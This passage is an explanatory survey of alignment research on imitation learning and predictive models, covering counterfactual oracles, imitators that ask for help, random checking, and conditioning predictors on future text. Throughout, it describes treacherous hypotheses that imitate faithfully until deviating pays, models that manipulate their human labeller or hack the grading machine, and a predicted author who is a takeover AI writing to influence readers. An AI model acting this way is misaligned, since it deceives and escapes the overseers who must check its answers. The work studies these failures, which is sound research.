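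Wei Dai, in *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes*, described this design in machine learning terms. Training never stops, and its questions are chosen at random. Erasing an answer means selecting that question for training. The oracle's score is then the distance between its answer and a label that someone produces without seeing that answer. Dai noted that Christiano's counterfactual oversight is the same idea applied to imitating humans.

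Amplification doesn't quite meet the condition on labels. Hugh can write his answer without seeing the model's answer to the same question, but he reads the current model's replies to his subquestions. A model could give replies that steer Hugh towards predictable conclusions, which would make his answers easier to match in later rounds. This steering wouldn't help a model that minimizes only its error on the present question.

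Commenters under Dai's post debated at length whether training produces such short-sighted models. One imagined an algorithm that scrambles a network whenever it fails and otherwise leaves it unchanged. After a long time, the remaining networks are those that arrange for their own future success, even though the algorithm evaluates only one question at a time. Another replied that most commonly used algorithms roughly optimize each episode separately. Hubinger thought that ordinary training might still produce far-sighted models because they may be simpler.

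The protection also fails if several groups each run an oracle with their own random draws. When one group erases its oracle's answer, the other oracles' predictions are still public and can influence events. The oracles could then learn from one another to make manipulative predictions.

### Asking when the leading hypotheses disagree

If questions are drawn at random, Hugh spends as many hours on easy ones as on hard ones. *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021) describes an imitator that queries the person when its prediction of what they would do is uncertain.

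The imitator keeps a list of hypotheses about the person, each with a weight that reflects how well it has predicted the person's choices so far. It takes the leading hypotheses seriously. A hypothesis counts as leading if its weight is at least a fraction α of the combined weight of itself and every hypothesis ranked above it. For each possible action a, the imitator takes the lowest probability that any leading hypothesis m gives to it. These lowest probabilities usually add up to less than 1, and the imitator uses what is left over to ask the person:

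P(ask) = 1 − Σ_a min_m P_m(a).

Suppose one leading hypothesis puts the chance that Hugh chooses tram design A at 90 percent and B at 10 percent, while another puts them at 60 and 40 percent. The imitator then chooses A with probability 60 percent, chooses B with probability 10 percent, and asks Hugh with probability 30 percent. If one hypothesis gives A a 100 percent chance and another gives B a 100 percent chance, the imitator always asks. It therefore sends Hugh the questions on which the functions that fit the record give different answers, and a random sample of questions would miss most of these.

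Taking the lowest probability also makes the imitator cautious. As long as the true hypothesis about Hugh is among the leading ones, the imitator never gives an answer by itself more often than Hugh would, so it gives no answer that Hugh would never give.

Cohen and colleagues tried this on a simulated travel agency. An employee recommends restaurants to three clients by making four yes-or-no choices, such as whether the restaurant should have a Michelin star. For each client and each choice, she says yes with probability 1/3, 2/3 or 1, so the imitator has 3^12 (about half a million) hypotheses about her. A client quits if the recommendations start to look as though they were based on someone else's preferences. In 20 runs of 32,768 steps each, the imitator asked for help an average of 487 times, and no client quit. Clients needed a recommendation in about three of every eight steps, so the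 imitator asked for help with roughly 4 percent of recommendations.

The mathematical guarantee covers settings that never restart, where a mistake may be permanent. If the true hypothesis starts with weight w, it stays among the leading hypotheses forever with probability at least 1 − α/w. In that case, the imitator's behaviour converges to the person's, and events that would be very unlikely with the person in charge remain unlikely with the imitator in charge. The probability that the imitator asks for help falls towards zero.

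These bounds are loose. In the travel example, if all hypotheses start with equal weight, the true one has less than a 1 in 100 million chance of ever dropping out. But the theorem that limits requests for help only bounds the sum of the cubed asking probabilities below about 2 × 10^50, and that sum cannot exceed 32,768 over 32,768 steps anyway, because each probability is at most 1. The bound on unlikely events also tightens slowly. If an event's probability under the person falls from one in a million to one in a trillion, the bound on its probability under the imitator shrinks by at most a factor of eight.

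The guarantee also requires the true hypothesis to be on the list, an assumption called realizability. Cohen and colleagues concede that this is unrealistic in many settings, since a computer model of a person will always differ from the person. They hope a good approximation would be enough but don't prove it. Designers must also set α well below w, and the paper gives no general method for estimating w.

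### Hypotheses that wait for their moment

Cohen announced the result in a post called *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, and Christiano replied with a difficult case. Suppose there are 1,000 equally weighted hypotheses about Hugh, of which one is true, and 1,000 decisions to make. On one decision, which nobody can identify in advance, all 999 false hypotheses predict the same catastrophic answer. On each of the others, one false hypothesis predicts a different answer from the rest, which all match the true one. The split is always 999 to one, so the imitator can't tell when the majority is wrong and has to consult Hugh every time.

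In cases like this, the number of requests grows in proportion to 1/w. Christiano thought that w was probably less than 2^(−10^14) for a real person, which would make the number of requests absurdly large. The problem is worse for a large tree of imitations. To keep the total extra risk small over N consultations, the extra risk in each must be about 1/N, and Christiano expected the number of requests to grow at least as fast as N.

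Cohen thought the case was unrealistic. Most false hypotheses are wrong about ordinary things, so each of Hugh's answers would eliminate a large share of them. Eventually the only false hypotheses left would be "treacherous" ones, which predict Hugh correctly until a false prediction would serve some other goal. The number of requests would then depend on how much weight the treacherous hypotheses have compared with the true one.

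Vanessa Kosoy, another alignment researcher, proposed a rule based on this comparison. The rule assumes that harmful hypotheses have a total weight of at most ε and that the true hypothesis has a weight of at least δ. The imitator answers A only if the weight behind A exceeds the weight behind B by more than ε, or if no hypothesis supports B. With a lead that large, A would have won even without the harmful hypotheses. The number of requests is roughly log2(1/ε) + ε/δ, or about 107 if ε is 1 percent and δ is 0.01 percent.

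Christiano agreed that this solved the problem for people whose answers involve no randomness. But he thought there was a significant chance that ε/δ was 2^100 or more. If a model of a person takes a trillion bits to describe, a treacherous model only 100 bits shorter would have 2^100 times the weight. Cohen guessed that the treacherous model would be longer, because it has to predict what Hugh would say and also determine when to deviate. Christiano answered that a program can be shorter than one of its own parts if it generates that part from a compressed description.

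Cohen and Hutter, in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, give another reason to expect few treacherous models. A neural network with a scheming part would also need a part that works out what a human would do, since the network has to imitate well during training. The scheming part would only pass that answer on during training, which requires no intelligence, so training should gradually remove the scheming part or repurpose it for something more useful. They admit that this argument isn't conclusive.

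Hubinger first objected that Cohen had assumed away the inner alignment problem by treating the trained model as a perfect Bayesian reasoner. He withdrew the objection after another commenter explained that the Bayesian updating represents the training process, which selects among hypotheses that may have goals of their own. Hubinger still thought most of the danger came from the ways gradient descent differs from Bayesian updating. The guarantee shows that asking for help can work in principle, but the models people train don't keep an explicit list of weighted hypotheses.

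### What a 1 percent check misses

Random checking needs no such list, but it can miss rare errors. Suppose the draw selects 1 percent of questions and the model gives 100 wrong answers. The chance that all of them escape checking is 0.99^100, or about 37 percent. The chance depends heavily on the checking rate and the number of errors:

| Wrong answers | Hugh checks 1 in 10,000 | Hugh checks 1 in 100 | Hugh checks 1 in 10 |
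|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.99% | 99% | 90% |
| 10 | 99.9% | 90% | 35% |
| 100 | 99% | 37% | 0.003% |
| 1,000 | 90% | 0.004% | almost 0% |

At a rate of 1 in 100, an average of 99 wrong answers reach people before Hugh checks one. This is tolerable if they are small errors in maintenance costs. If a single wrong answer can cause a disaster, the top row applies, and even a model that cannot predict which answers Hugh will check will probably get one bad answer past him. Yudkowsky's estimate of 14 million days of human thought is for an even harder case, a predictor that cheats with a tiny probability on any one message.

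Christiano later made this limit explicit. In *Low stakes alignment*, he calls a situation low-stakes if people care very little about any small number of decisions. Designers can then keep collecting answers and retraining, and the model's mistakes in the meantime cost little. His goal is for the total loss, compared with an aligned model, to grow no faster than

ρ × k × √T,

where ρ is the most that one decision can matter, k is the number of decisions the model makes before retraining catches up, and T is the total number of decisions. If ρ is 1 and k is 100, this equals 100,000 for a million decisions, or 0.1 per decision. For 100 million decisions, it equals a million, or 0.01 per decision. But if one decision can destroy everything of value, ρ is as large as the total at stake and the bound is useless.

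Researchers have proved bounds of this kind only for problems simpler than training neural networks, though Christiano expects something similar to hold there. He treats catastrophes as a separate part of alignment that still needs a solution. He also warns that low stakes don't guarantee safety, because a situation can get worse through thousands of small decisions that nobody understands.

In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) study the high-stakes case with an agent that can ask a mentor what to do. They multiply the chances of avoiding catastrophe at each step, so a 99.9 percent chance on each of 1,000 steps leaves only a 37 percent chance overall. They prove that, in general, an agent must either keep asking at a constant rate or be almost certain to cause a catastrophe, even if the mentor would always avoid one.

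More encouragingly, they also prove that if the mentor's policy for choosing actions belongs to a known class that is simple enough to learn by standard methods, both the rate of asking and the total extra risk of catastrophe can fall to zero over time. The agent decides when to ask by using the similarity between situations instead of Bayesian inference, so the result requires that an action that is safe in one situation be almost as safe in similar ones. Two tram questions with the same costs would have to count as very different if only one involves a poor district. Plaut and colleagues also assume that the mentor's policy never changes, whereas Hugh's answers change as the model he consults improves.

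### Questions that Hugh never gets

The sample is fair only if the draw can select every question and Hugh answers whatever it selects. Suppose 2 percent of the million daily questions would each take him more than a week, and he skips them. Then 20,000 answers a day have no chance of being checked, and the model may recognise these questions by their difficulty. The checked questions are a fair sample of only the other 98 percent. Christiano regards the step from questions people can evaluate to questions they can't as a core problem that designers can't assume away by choosing a good objective.

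The draw also has to include subquestions, so that Hugh sometimes looks up a figure like the maintenance cost for design B himself. If the draw covers only the questions that users ask, he can't catch an error in that figure, because the model gives him the same wrong one. Designers can do without the infinite tree because they check single links of it, but every kind of link has to have a chance of selection.

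Even then, a fair sample of this month's questions may not represent next month's. Each round of amplification produces a more capable model, and people will bring it harder questions. Suppose they start asking 10,000 questions a week about tunnels. If Hugh answers 1 percent of them as a check, the designers get about 100 of his answers in the first week, while about 9,900 of the model's answers go out unchecked. Further training should eventually correct the errors, but Dai cautions that an oracle built with current techniques might perform very badly while it adjusts, possibly in a malign way.

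### Checking against the stored answer

All of these methods compare the model with a stored answer. If a faulty form replaces Hugh's choice with "A" after long sessions, random checks will give designers a fair sample of what the form stores. The imitator that asks for help has the same problem. When a model of Hugh and a model of the form disagree, it sends the question to Hugh, but the form returns "A" and the model of Hugh loses weight.

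Alex Turner raised a similar objection under Dai's post, pointing out that a physical machine computes the oracle's score and that the oracle might be able to interfere with it. One model might optimize for matching the label. Another might optimize for a lower number from the grading machine, which it could also get by hacking the machine. The two behave identically in every training episode without hacking, so random checks can't tell them apart.

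Dai then noticed that the first model might not be safe either, because it could get a match by changing the label. Designers would want a model that tries to match the label while reasoning as if it had no influence over it, which seemed to Dai a rather unnatural agent for training to produce. In amplification, the model wouldn't need to break into a computer to change the label, because Hugh reads its replies before he writes his answer. Designers can catch a faulty form by asking Hugh what he chose, but if the model's replies have misled him, he will confirm the wrong answer.

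## Predicting a human process in a world that will not occur

Every check on the amplification loop depends on someone occasionally asking Hugh a question. In some proposals, nobody asks him anything. Designers instead use a language model to predict what people would write under much better conditions than ours, for example after thirty years of undisturbed research. Those thirty years will not occur, so nobody can sample a day from them and compare it with the model's prediction. Designers can only describe the process they have in mind and hope that the model predicts that process.

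### Selecting texts and changing the world

A pure predictor treats a prompt as the start of a document and predicts the rest by conditioning. Of the documents our world might produce, it considers only those that start with the prompt and looks at how they continue. An intervention, written as "do" in Wentworth's formula, instead changes the world that produces the document.

Suppose designers want to know which tram design Hugh would choose after a year of study. He has a job and almost never gets a free year. Imagine 100,000 possible worlds to which the predictor assigns equal probability. In 100 of them, Hugh finds the time and publishes a report called "The trams after a year of study". In another 1,000, a firm that wants to build design B publishes a report with the same title under Hugh's name. The other 98,900 contain no such report. After a year of study, Hugh would choose A 80 percent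 of the time, while the firm always recommends B.

If the designers prompt the predictor with the title and Hugh's name, 1,100 worlds fit, and Hugh wrote the report in 100 of them:

P(A | title) = (100 / 1,100) × 0.8 ≈ 7%.

To intervene, they would take all 100,000 worlds, give Hugh the year in each one, and read what he wrote:

P(A | do(Hugh studies for a year)) = 80%.

The predictor correctly outputs 7 percent, because that is how often a report with this title recommends A, but the designers wanted the answer to a different question.

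Even with proof that Hugh wrote the report, some of the gap would remain. The 80 percent figure depends on his free years coming at random. If he mostly gets a free year when the town has dismissed him for opposing design B, the reports he writes in those years will favour A more often than they would if somebody gave him the time.

### A post from the year 2050

Wentworth built his 2022 critique of human mimicry on this distinction. He examined a plan to simulate a group of alignment researchers and let them solve the problem. He called it easily the best of the "Dumb Alignment Ideas", because it should do no worse than the real researchers. He assumed that inner alignment was solved, so that prediction really is the model's objective. The remaining difficulty is specifying the target, which makes it a pointers problem even in his narrow sense.

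In the ideal version, engineers copy the researchers' minds into a computer and run them for a long time in a stable environment. But people usually have in mind a prompt, such as a request for one of Wentworth's posts from the year 2050. If the model can't extrapolate far beyond the text it has seen, it will produce more of what he already writes. If it extrapolates very well, it may correctly predict that AI will have taken over the world by 2050. The most likely author of a post under his name would then be an AI far more capable than any person, writing to influence whoever reads it. This AI corresponds to the firm that publishes under Hugh's name.

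A useful model has to extrapolate far enough to produce something new but not so far that it predicts the impostor. Wentworth didn't know how wide that range is or whether it is wide enough to be useful. He was more confident that near dates are safer than distant ones.

Simulated researchers avoid the impostor because no AI takes over in their environment. A prompt can't put them there, so Wentworth thought someone would have to change the model's internals. He mentioned recent experiments in which researchers did this with a GPT model and got decent answers to counterfactual questions. He doubted the method could yet handle anything as complicated as a world in which AI doesn't take over and researchers solve alignment.

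He still thought that if a very capable model of this kind arrived next month and nobody could delay its release, people should prompt it for alignment research. They should start with the near future and read each result before asking for more, in case it contains a warning. He didn't expect this to work, but he knew of no better immediate plan.

### Five bits and twenty bits

Wentworth's general claim is that human mimicry "can buy only a limited number of bits". He measures how much help humanity needs by the chance p that things go well without it, converted into bits:

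log2(1/p).

If the predictor assigns humanity a 1-in-32 chance of surviving advanced AI on its present course, the plan has to supply 5 bits. If the chance is one in a million, the plan has to supply about 20. Suppose a post under Wentworth's name appears in every possible 2050, and an AI writes it wherever AI has taken over. The predicted post then has a 97 percent chance of coming from an AI in the 5-bit case and a 99.9999 percent chance in the 20-bit case.

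These are the predictor's odds, which may differ from anyone else's. One reader took the argument to assume that humanity is almost certainly doomed. Wentworth replied that the argument depends on how certain the predictor is. People may be unsure how things will turn out, but a system that can extrapolate decades ahead can probably make a confident prediction one way or the other.

Changing the model's internals so that AI doesn't take over helps less in the 20-bit case. A one-in-a-million event such as an asteroid strike is a negligible part of a 1-in-32 chance of AI not taking over, but such events could account for nearly all of a one-in-a-million chance. Wentworth's list of them includes nuclear war, intervention by aliens and time travel, and researchers would be working normally in almost none of these futures. Designers would therefore have to specify their counterfactual in much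 more detail than "AI does not take over".

A commenter objected that an unlikely world isn't necessarily hard to predict. If rain and sunshine are equally likely each day, the weather on twenty particular days also takes 20 bits to specify, yet it is harmless and the model can easily continue from it. The commenter suggested that designers could exploit this by specifying weather that affects turnout in important districts, so that the winning politicians regulate AI strictly.

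The danger is that the predictor may attribute such convenient weather to an AI that controls it. The same discussion gives the example of ten coins on a table, all showing heads. This would happen by chance once in 1,024 tries, but anyone who walks in will assume that somebody arranged the coins. Even if people set all ten coins to heads on only 1 table in 100, seeing ten heads raises the probability that somebody arranged them to 91 percent. The number of bits is therefore only a rough measure of the risk, which also depends on whether something dangerous would explain the same observation better than luck or human effort does.

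### Restarted days and invented worlds

Another commenter thought that amplification-style recursion would help a lot. The model repeatedly simulates one working day in the present, rather than a researcher in 2050. Each time, the simulated researcher wakes with no memory of the earlier days but has a written record of all the work so far. Now and then, the real researcher can answer a question to check that the model's predictions are still accurate.

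This shortens the period in which an AI could take over, though it doesn't remove the risk. Thirty years of research is about 7,500 working days. Suppose the predictor gives each simulated day a 1-in-10,000 chance of containing a takeover, and draws each day independently. The chance that at least one day goes wrong is then

1 − 0.9999^7,500 ≈ 53%,

and the notes from that day go to every later one. The commenter's answer was that the AI may know enough about the present to be confident that no takeover is happening. In that case all 7,500 days are safe together.

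Others proposed staying even closer to existing text by simulating thousands of today's researchers in parallel. The simulated researchers would produce and criticise ideas quickly and pass the promising ones to real people. The model would have to extrapolate less, because it would be producing more work of a familiar kind, but this approach also gives up the insights that would take decades to reach.

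One reader questioned whether prompts are confined to our world, since models can train on plenty of fiction set in other worlds. Wentworth answered that authors in our world wrote all of that fiction. He wants the text that a researcher in a safer world would actually write, which today's authors can only imagine, and nobody would need to predict it if they already knew its contents.

The reader thought that enough prompting could still get the model to represent the right context. Wentworth agreed that this might work for a date, because the training text covers many years and a model could learn how writing changes over time. But all the text comes from one world, so it doesn't show how writing differs between worlds where AI will take over and worlds where it won't. This is a severe case of stored answers that fit several functions, because more text from the same world will never distinguish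 between those functions. Wentworth allowed one exception, a prompt containing a complete program for simulating researchers in a safe environment, but anyone able to write that program would already have solved the problem without the model.

### What an AI could have arranged

In *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023), Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues examined the same failure at length and looked for ways around it. They describe a predictor as if it watched the world through a camera. A language model's camera is the process that turns events into web pages and web pages into training data. Designers can condition only on what the camera would show. For example, they can specify that a website carries a solution to alignment with signed endorsements from well-known researchers, but they can't specify that a human wrote the solution.

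The better the requested text, the less likely it is that a person wrote it. In 1990, an exceptionally strong game of chess was evidence of strong players, but by 2022 it was evidence of a chess program. A complete solution to alignment that appears within a year might likewise have been written by a deceptive AI to manipulate its readers. This risk doesn't depend on the predictor having seen such an AI or being very capable itself, since even a human researcher trying to write what a hostile superintelligence would write would be a bad source of advice.

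The paper derives a limit on what designers can safely ask for. Let q be the probability, according to the predictor, that a hostile superintelligence already exists, and let h be the probability that people would produce the requested observation without it. In the worst case, the AI knows what the designers will ask for and can always arrange for it to appear. By Bayes' rule,

P(AI | observation) = q / (q + (1 − q) × h).

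If q is 1 in 10,000, the results are:

| Chance that people would produce the observation | Chance that an AI arranged it |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 1% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 9% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 50% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 99% |

Once h falls below q, the predictor is more likely to be predicting an AI than a person. This makes Wentworth's limit more exact, because q affects how unlikely a scenario designers can use.

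Hubinger and colleagues consider many remedies, but most run into this limit or create a new problem. Designers could condition the model on a nuclear war that a few safety researchers survive, which would make it unlikely that anyone builds a dangerous AI later. But this can't rule out an AI that already exists and has faked the news of the war. Training only on old text lowers q, because a hostile AI was less likely to exist in the past, but it discards recent data. Removing all AI-written text from the training data might teach a model never to predict AI authors, but a real superintelligence could persuade people to write what it wanted. The most modest remedy is to ask less of the model, by trying increasingly unlikely prompts and stopping when the answers no longer improve. Hubinger and colleagues concede that this will never safely produce anything beyond what some conceivable human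 society could achieve.

The plan with the restarted days also has a problem here. If a researcher wakes to find thirty years of notes on the desk, the most likely explanation in our world is that an AI wrote them. Hubinger and colleagues think this rules out most schemes that pass a model's output back to it as input. The amplification loop partly avoids this, because a real person does read the model's replies. But the training data then contain AI-written text, which raises the probability that an AI wrote any given passage. Hubinger and colleagues say that some versions of amplification might overcome this, but they are pessimistic about the approach for models of this kind.

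One suggestion in the paper resembles the counterfactual oracle. People would commit to ignoring the predictor's output whenever a random number generator gives a certain number, and designers would condition on that number. Since the commitment is real, a world where that number comes up isn't especially strange, and no AI can control a truly random draw. But the camera records only a report of the draw, which an AI could have faked.

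The paper includes a few informal tests of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 models. Given the title "A full solution to the AI alignment problem", one model wrote that there is no single solution. When the same title was attributed to a technical report by ARC, an alignment research group, the model wrote that the report contained a full solution. Another model ended an article about the future of AI with a line crediting "an AI writer". That model also often judged newspaper articles to be fake when they were dated after 2022, even if it had accepted the same articles with earlier dates. Hubinger and colleagues tentatively concluded that it treated text about the future as fiction, as one would expect from Wentworth's reply about fiction.

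These tests are weak evidence. The models had received further training after learning to predict text, and one gave different outputs when the researchers repeated a prompt later. The judgments about dates were also erratic. The same article could fail with the date 2050 and pass with 2100, and the model accepted reports of midterm elections in years that don't have any.

### Writing the intervention down

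If a prompt can't change the world it describes, designers could try to write the change into the AI's goal. The question-answer counterfactual interval, or QACI (pronounced "quashy"), is the most developed attempt among the proposals discussed here. *the qaci alignment plan table of contents* collects the work on it, most of which comes from the research group Orthogonal.

The proposal starts with one real consultation. Suppose Hugh receives a question in a file, works on it for a week (the interval), and saves his answer in a second file. The AI's goal depends on what the second file would have contained if the first had held a different question. The two files serve to pick Hugh out from everything else in the history of the world, not as training data about him.

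*a rough sketch of formal aligned AI using QACI* describes how to do this mathematically. A function called a "carver" splits a world into one piece of data, such as Hugh's question, and everything else. It also supplies a way to put another piece of data in the same place, and a way to extract the corresponding piece from a different world. With one such split for the question and another for the answer, the procedure is:

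1. Find the question file in a mathematical description of the world.
2. Replace its contents with a new question.
3. Work out how the following week would go.
4. Read whatever is in the place where Hugh saved his answer.

This is an intervention in the sense of the tram example. The AI doesn't search for worlds in which somebody happened to ask Hugh the new question, so it doesn't matter how unlikely those worlds are. The interval is also in the past, so the AI can't change Hugh or persuade him of anything.

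The reference problem comes back in the first and last steps. If the town's computer keeps a backup of the question file, the same data exist in two places, and a procedure that changed the backup would leave Hugh reading the old question and return his old answer every time. According to the sketch, its extraction method will return garbage in the vast majority of other worlds, and the hope is that the cases where it works will outweigh the noise. One commenter on the proposal suggested that aliens somewhere might be faking the whole scene for every possible stream of data.

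Leake and Persson later wrote the scheme out from the bottom up in *formalizing the qaci alignment formal goal*, and said they believed most of the critical details were filled in. Designers with a complete formula would still need to build an AI that pursues it, which is Ngo's motivation problem, and nobody could check the answer to a new question by looking at the world. The proposal shows that designers can state a counterfactual without relying on a prompt. Whether the statement picks out Hugh and his week depends on the hope about noise being correct, which the sketch does not prove.

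Trott's one-sentence goal in *Alignment*, to do what a chosen person would have wanted, specifies its counterfactual much more simply. The person lived before superintelligence, for a reason similar to QACI's. Trott thinks alignment is difficult because people are trying to control something that can manipulate them.

Even if a model obeyed the sentence instead of continuing it as text, the sentence might not have a single meaning. One commenter recognised it as a one-person version of coherent extrapolated volition, an older MIRI proposal that an AI should do what people would want if they knew more and could reflect for longer. Another commenter listed many objections to that proposal. The order in which people hear arguments, and their mood at the time, can affect which arguments they come to trust. There is also no standard way to make a person wiser, so somebody has to choose what the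 person reads and whom they talk to.

Defenders replied that people already reflect on their preferences and can tell that some ways of reflecting are better than others. One guessed that the result of reflection would be fairly stable for someone twice as smart who thought for ten times as long, even if it had no clear limit with unlimited time. Stopping there is sensible, but designers then have to choose the conditions of reflection as well as the person, as they do with HCH.

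### Growing beyond the examples

Most people no longer use language models as pure predictors. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) describes an assistant as a character. In this account, a model learns to simulate many characters from its training text, and later training selects and refines one of them. Hubinger and colleagues had advised against asking a predictor for the words of an AI, because the predicted AI may not be safe. Using a modern assistant is roughly what they advised against, although developers train the character they want instead of relying on the model's prediction of an AI.

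A post from March 2026, *I'm Bearish On Personas For ASI Safety*, accepts this account for the sake of argument and asks what happens if further training makes the character superintelligent. It judges the model against what people would come to value if they grew into superintelligences by methods they endorsed, perhaps with thousands of years to think. This is a human process that will not occur, though the post doesn't discuss HCH. According to the post, today's models learn human values by building a pointer to a character who is mostly a model of a type of human. The training text contains no superintelligence that is kind and human-like for the pointer to pick out, so the model has to extrapolate. The post expects it to do so badly, because large amounts of reinforcement learning on programming and mathematics are nothing like the way people learn and reflect.

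Both this failure and the one in Wentworth's reply about fiction arise because no existing text shows what the target would do. Wentworth's predictor may accurately predict the wrong author, but here the training itself turns the character into something no author wrote.

Commenters raised reasonable objections. One pointed out that people who tried to make themselves superintelligent would also have no examples to follow, so it is unfair to compare AI training with an unspecified ideal. Another doubted that a model would suddenly start guessing how a superintelligence behaves once it reached some threshold, and expected its earlier motives to persist. If so, the character that developers select today matters more than the lack of examples.

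Researchers also disagree about how dangerous imitation is when the model does imitate a human. Cohen and Hutter conclude that advanced imitators would probably not cause human extinction, but most of the arguments they answer involve some subroutine inside the imitator. Even a perfect predictor would produce Wentworth's impostor, without any rogue subroutine. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, a paper from the AI safety nonprofit LawZero, warns that successful imitation could also be dangerous in a system with superhuman abilities, because a model that learns to imitate what people write may pick up human drives.

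A last objection to the March 2026 post was that nobody has to align a superintelligence directly. Developers could instead aim to build AIs that do safety research at about human level, and let them do the next part of the alignment work. These AIs would be imitating people who exist, and developers could compare the AIs' work with that of those people.

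## What trained imitators have been found to track

Comparing an imitator's output with that of the person it imitates shows how often the two agree, but not what the imitator has learned. Researchers can find out more when they know the process that produced the training data. They can look for traces of that process inside the model, or give the model a new task that should be easy for anything that has learned the process.

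None of the experiments that follow tests HCH itself. Their hidden processes are small random machines, planets, people answering questionnaires, and language models that prefer owls. In most of them, the data also record the process accurately, so the results can't show whether a model would follow the data or the process if the two differed.

### Following a hidden machine

A very simple machine with hidden states prints a 0, then a 1, then a random digit, and repeats this forever. Someone who starts reading partway through doesn't know where the machine is in its cycle but can work out the odds. *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (Shai, Marzen and colleagues, 2024) uses this machine to explain belief states. A belief state is the set of probabilities that an ideal reader would give to the machine's hidden states after seeing its output so far.

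| Digits seen | What the machine will print next | Chance that the next digit is 0 | Chance that the digit after it is 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | The fixed 0, the fixed 1 or the random digit, with equal odds | 50% | 50% |
| 0, then 1 | Certainly the random digit | 50% | 100% |
| 1, then 0 | The fixed 0 or the fixed 1, with equal odds | 50% | 25% |

The next digit has 50/50 odds in every row. A model that tracked the machine's state would distinguish the rows, which a model that kept only those odds could not do.

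Shai and colleagues trained transformers, the type of neural network behind most language models, on the output of two other machines and looked for belief states inside the transformers. Each layer of a transformer adds its output to a list of numbers called the residual stream. A linear probe uses linear regression to estimate a quantity from these numbers. Researchers score the probe with R², which is 1 if it recovers the quantity exactly and 0 if it does no better than always guessing the average.

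One machine had three hidden states, and its belief states formed a fractal. The same fractal appeared in a flat slice of the network's 64-number residual stream. It disappeared when the researchers shuffled the belief states so that they no longer matched the inputs.

The other machine prints two random digits and then a third that depends on whether they differ. It has 36 belief states, many of which give the same odds for the next digit. Shai and colleagues measured the distances between the network's representations of these belief states. Those distances closely matched the true distances between belief states (R² = 0.95) but not the distances between next-digit odds (R² = 0.31), so the network had kept distinctions that made no difference to the odds of the next digit.

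These networks were small and had been trained only on the output of one machine. In *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested six ordinary language models that had never trained on such data. They put 20,000 letters from a hidden machine into the prompt and probed the model's activations (the numbers inside it) over the last 5,000. Across 40 machines, the best probe for each combination of machine and model had an R² between 0.83 and 0.99.

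Balcells and colleagues also replaced the belief state at the last few letters with a different one. The model's predictions moved towards those that fit the new belief state, whereas inserting a random belief state had no such effect. This is evidence that the model uses the belief state to make predictions. But a belief state includes the odds for the next letter, and changing those odds alone might have produced the effect. The researchers leave open whether the rest of the belief state affects later predictions.

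The models' predictions were worse than the probe results suggest. The study's main model was typically about as accurate as a simple predictor that uses only the last three to five letters. A probe can therefore find a fairly good representation of a process in a model even when the model's predictions make poor use of it.

Real text has many hidden causes, and Jerpelea (2026) added another in *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text*. A teacher model wrote ordinary English while a program nudged its activations in one of eight directions, arranged in a ring. At each token (a word or part of a word), the program had a 95 percent chance of keeping the same direction and otherwise moved to a neighbouring one. A student model with 110 million parameters then trained from scratch on 400,000 of these short documents.

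A probe of the student recovered the ideal reader's belief about the current direction with an R² of 0.49. Its best guess was right 58 percent of the time, compared with 76 percent for an ideal reader with access to the teacher. But a control student, trained on text in which the direction could jump anywhere on the ring, reached an R² of 0.41 on the same documents. Most of the score therefore came from information about how each direction affects the text, and only 0.08 from information about how the direction moves. Jerpelea found clearer evidence in how the student arranged the eight directions internally. Of the 2,520 possible orders around a ring, the true one fitted this arrangement best. In the control students, the true order fitted no better than a typical one.

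These results are evidence against the view that predictors learn only surface patterns. But they don't suggest that an imitator would follow Hugh rather than the record. An ideal reader tracks whatever process produces the text. If a faulty form changes Hugh's answer after long sessions, that process is Hugh plus the form, and the reader's belief state would include the chance that the session has lasted more than an hour.

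### Orbits without Newton

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) used a different kind of test and reached a more pessimistic conclusion. They simulated ten million solar systems using Newton's laws and trained a transformer to predict each planet's next position. Its predictions had an R² above 0.9999 on solar systems outside its training data.

They then trained the network a little further, or fine-tuned it, to output the gravitational force on each planet. Newton's law gives this force in terms of the two masses and the distance between them. After training on 1 percent of the true forces in our own solar system, the network still predicted the others poorly. The researchers repeated the exercise with 10,000 simulated systems and searched for the formula that best summarised the network's predictions. They got a different nonsensical formula for each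 of five samples, and three of the five formulas left out distance. When they gave another model the true masses, positions and velocities, the same search recovered Newton's law.

Some of this failure may be due to the data. The force on a planet depends on the planet's own mass, but an orbit reveals very little about that mass, because a light planet and a heavier one on the same path move almost identically.

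In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) found another cause. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and treated every bin as a separate word, so the network had to learn which bins were close together. It learned this only roughly. A probe for position in its representation of the bins had an R² of 0.86, and a circular orbit came out as four blurred clouds.

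Liu and colleagues trained new networks on exact coordinates, adding some noise so that small errors wouldn't build up. The networks then predicted orbits well, but what they represented depended on how many past positions they could see:

| Positions the network can see | R² for gravitational force | R² for the shape of the ellipse |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | about 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 | about 0.9 | about 0.998 |

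The network that could see 100 positions appeared to fit an ellipse and continue the curve, as the astronomer Johannes Kepler did, while the one that could see only two represented forces, as Newton did. The first network made more accurate predictions, so choosing the best predictor would have meant choosing the one that appeared to fit ellipses.

A probe with an R² of 0.9 still recovers most of the variation in a quantity, so the contrast is less sharp than it sounds. Kepler's model was also not a mistake on the training data. Each simulation had one planet and a fixed sun, for which Kepler's ellipses and Newton's forces predict the same path, and the network's design determined which one it learned. The two would predict different paths if a second large planet pulled on the first.

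Vafa and colleagues also tested models trained to predict moves in Othello. They fine-tuned each model on small datasets that gave every board position a random label of 0 or 1. A model that represents the board should give the same label to two games that lead to the same position, and often give different labels to different positions. A transformer trained on 20 million games scored 0.70 on the first requirement and 0.62 on the second, where 1 is perfect. An untrained transformer scored 0.71 and 0.84.

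The trained models tended to confuse positions that allow the same next moves. When the researchers fine-tuned a model to draw the board, it often drew a wrong board that had the correct set of legal moves. An equivalent model of Hugh would group tram questions by the answer he gave. It would put "A, because it is cheaper" together with "A, because it serves the poor district", and would have trouble with a question where the two reasons favor different answers.

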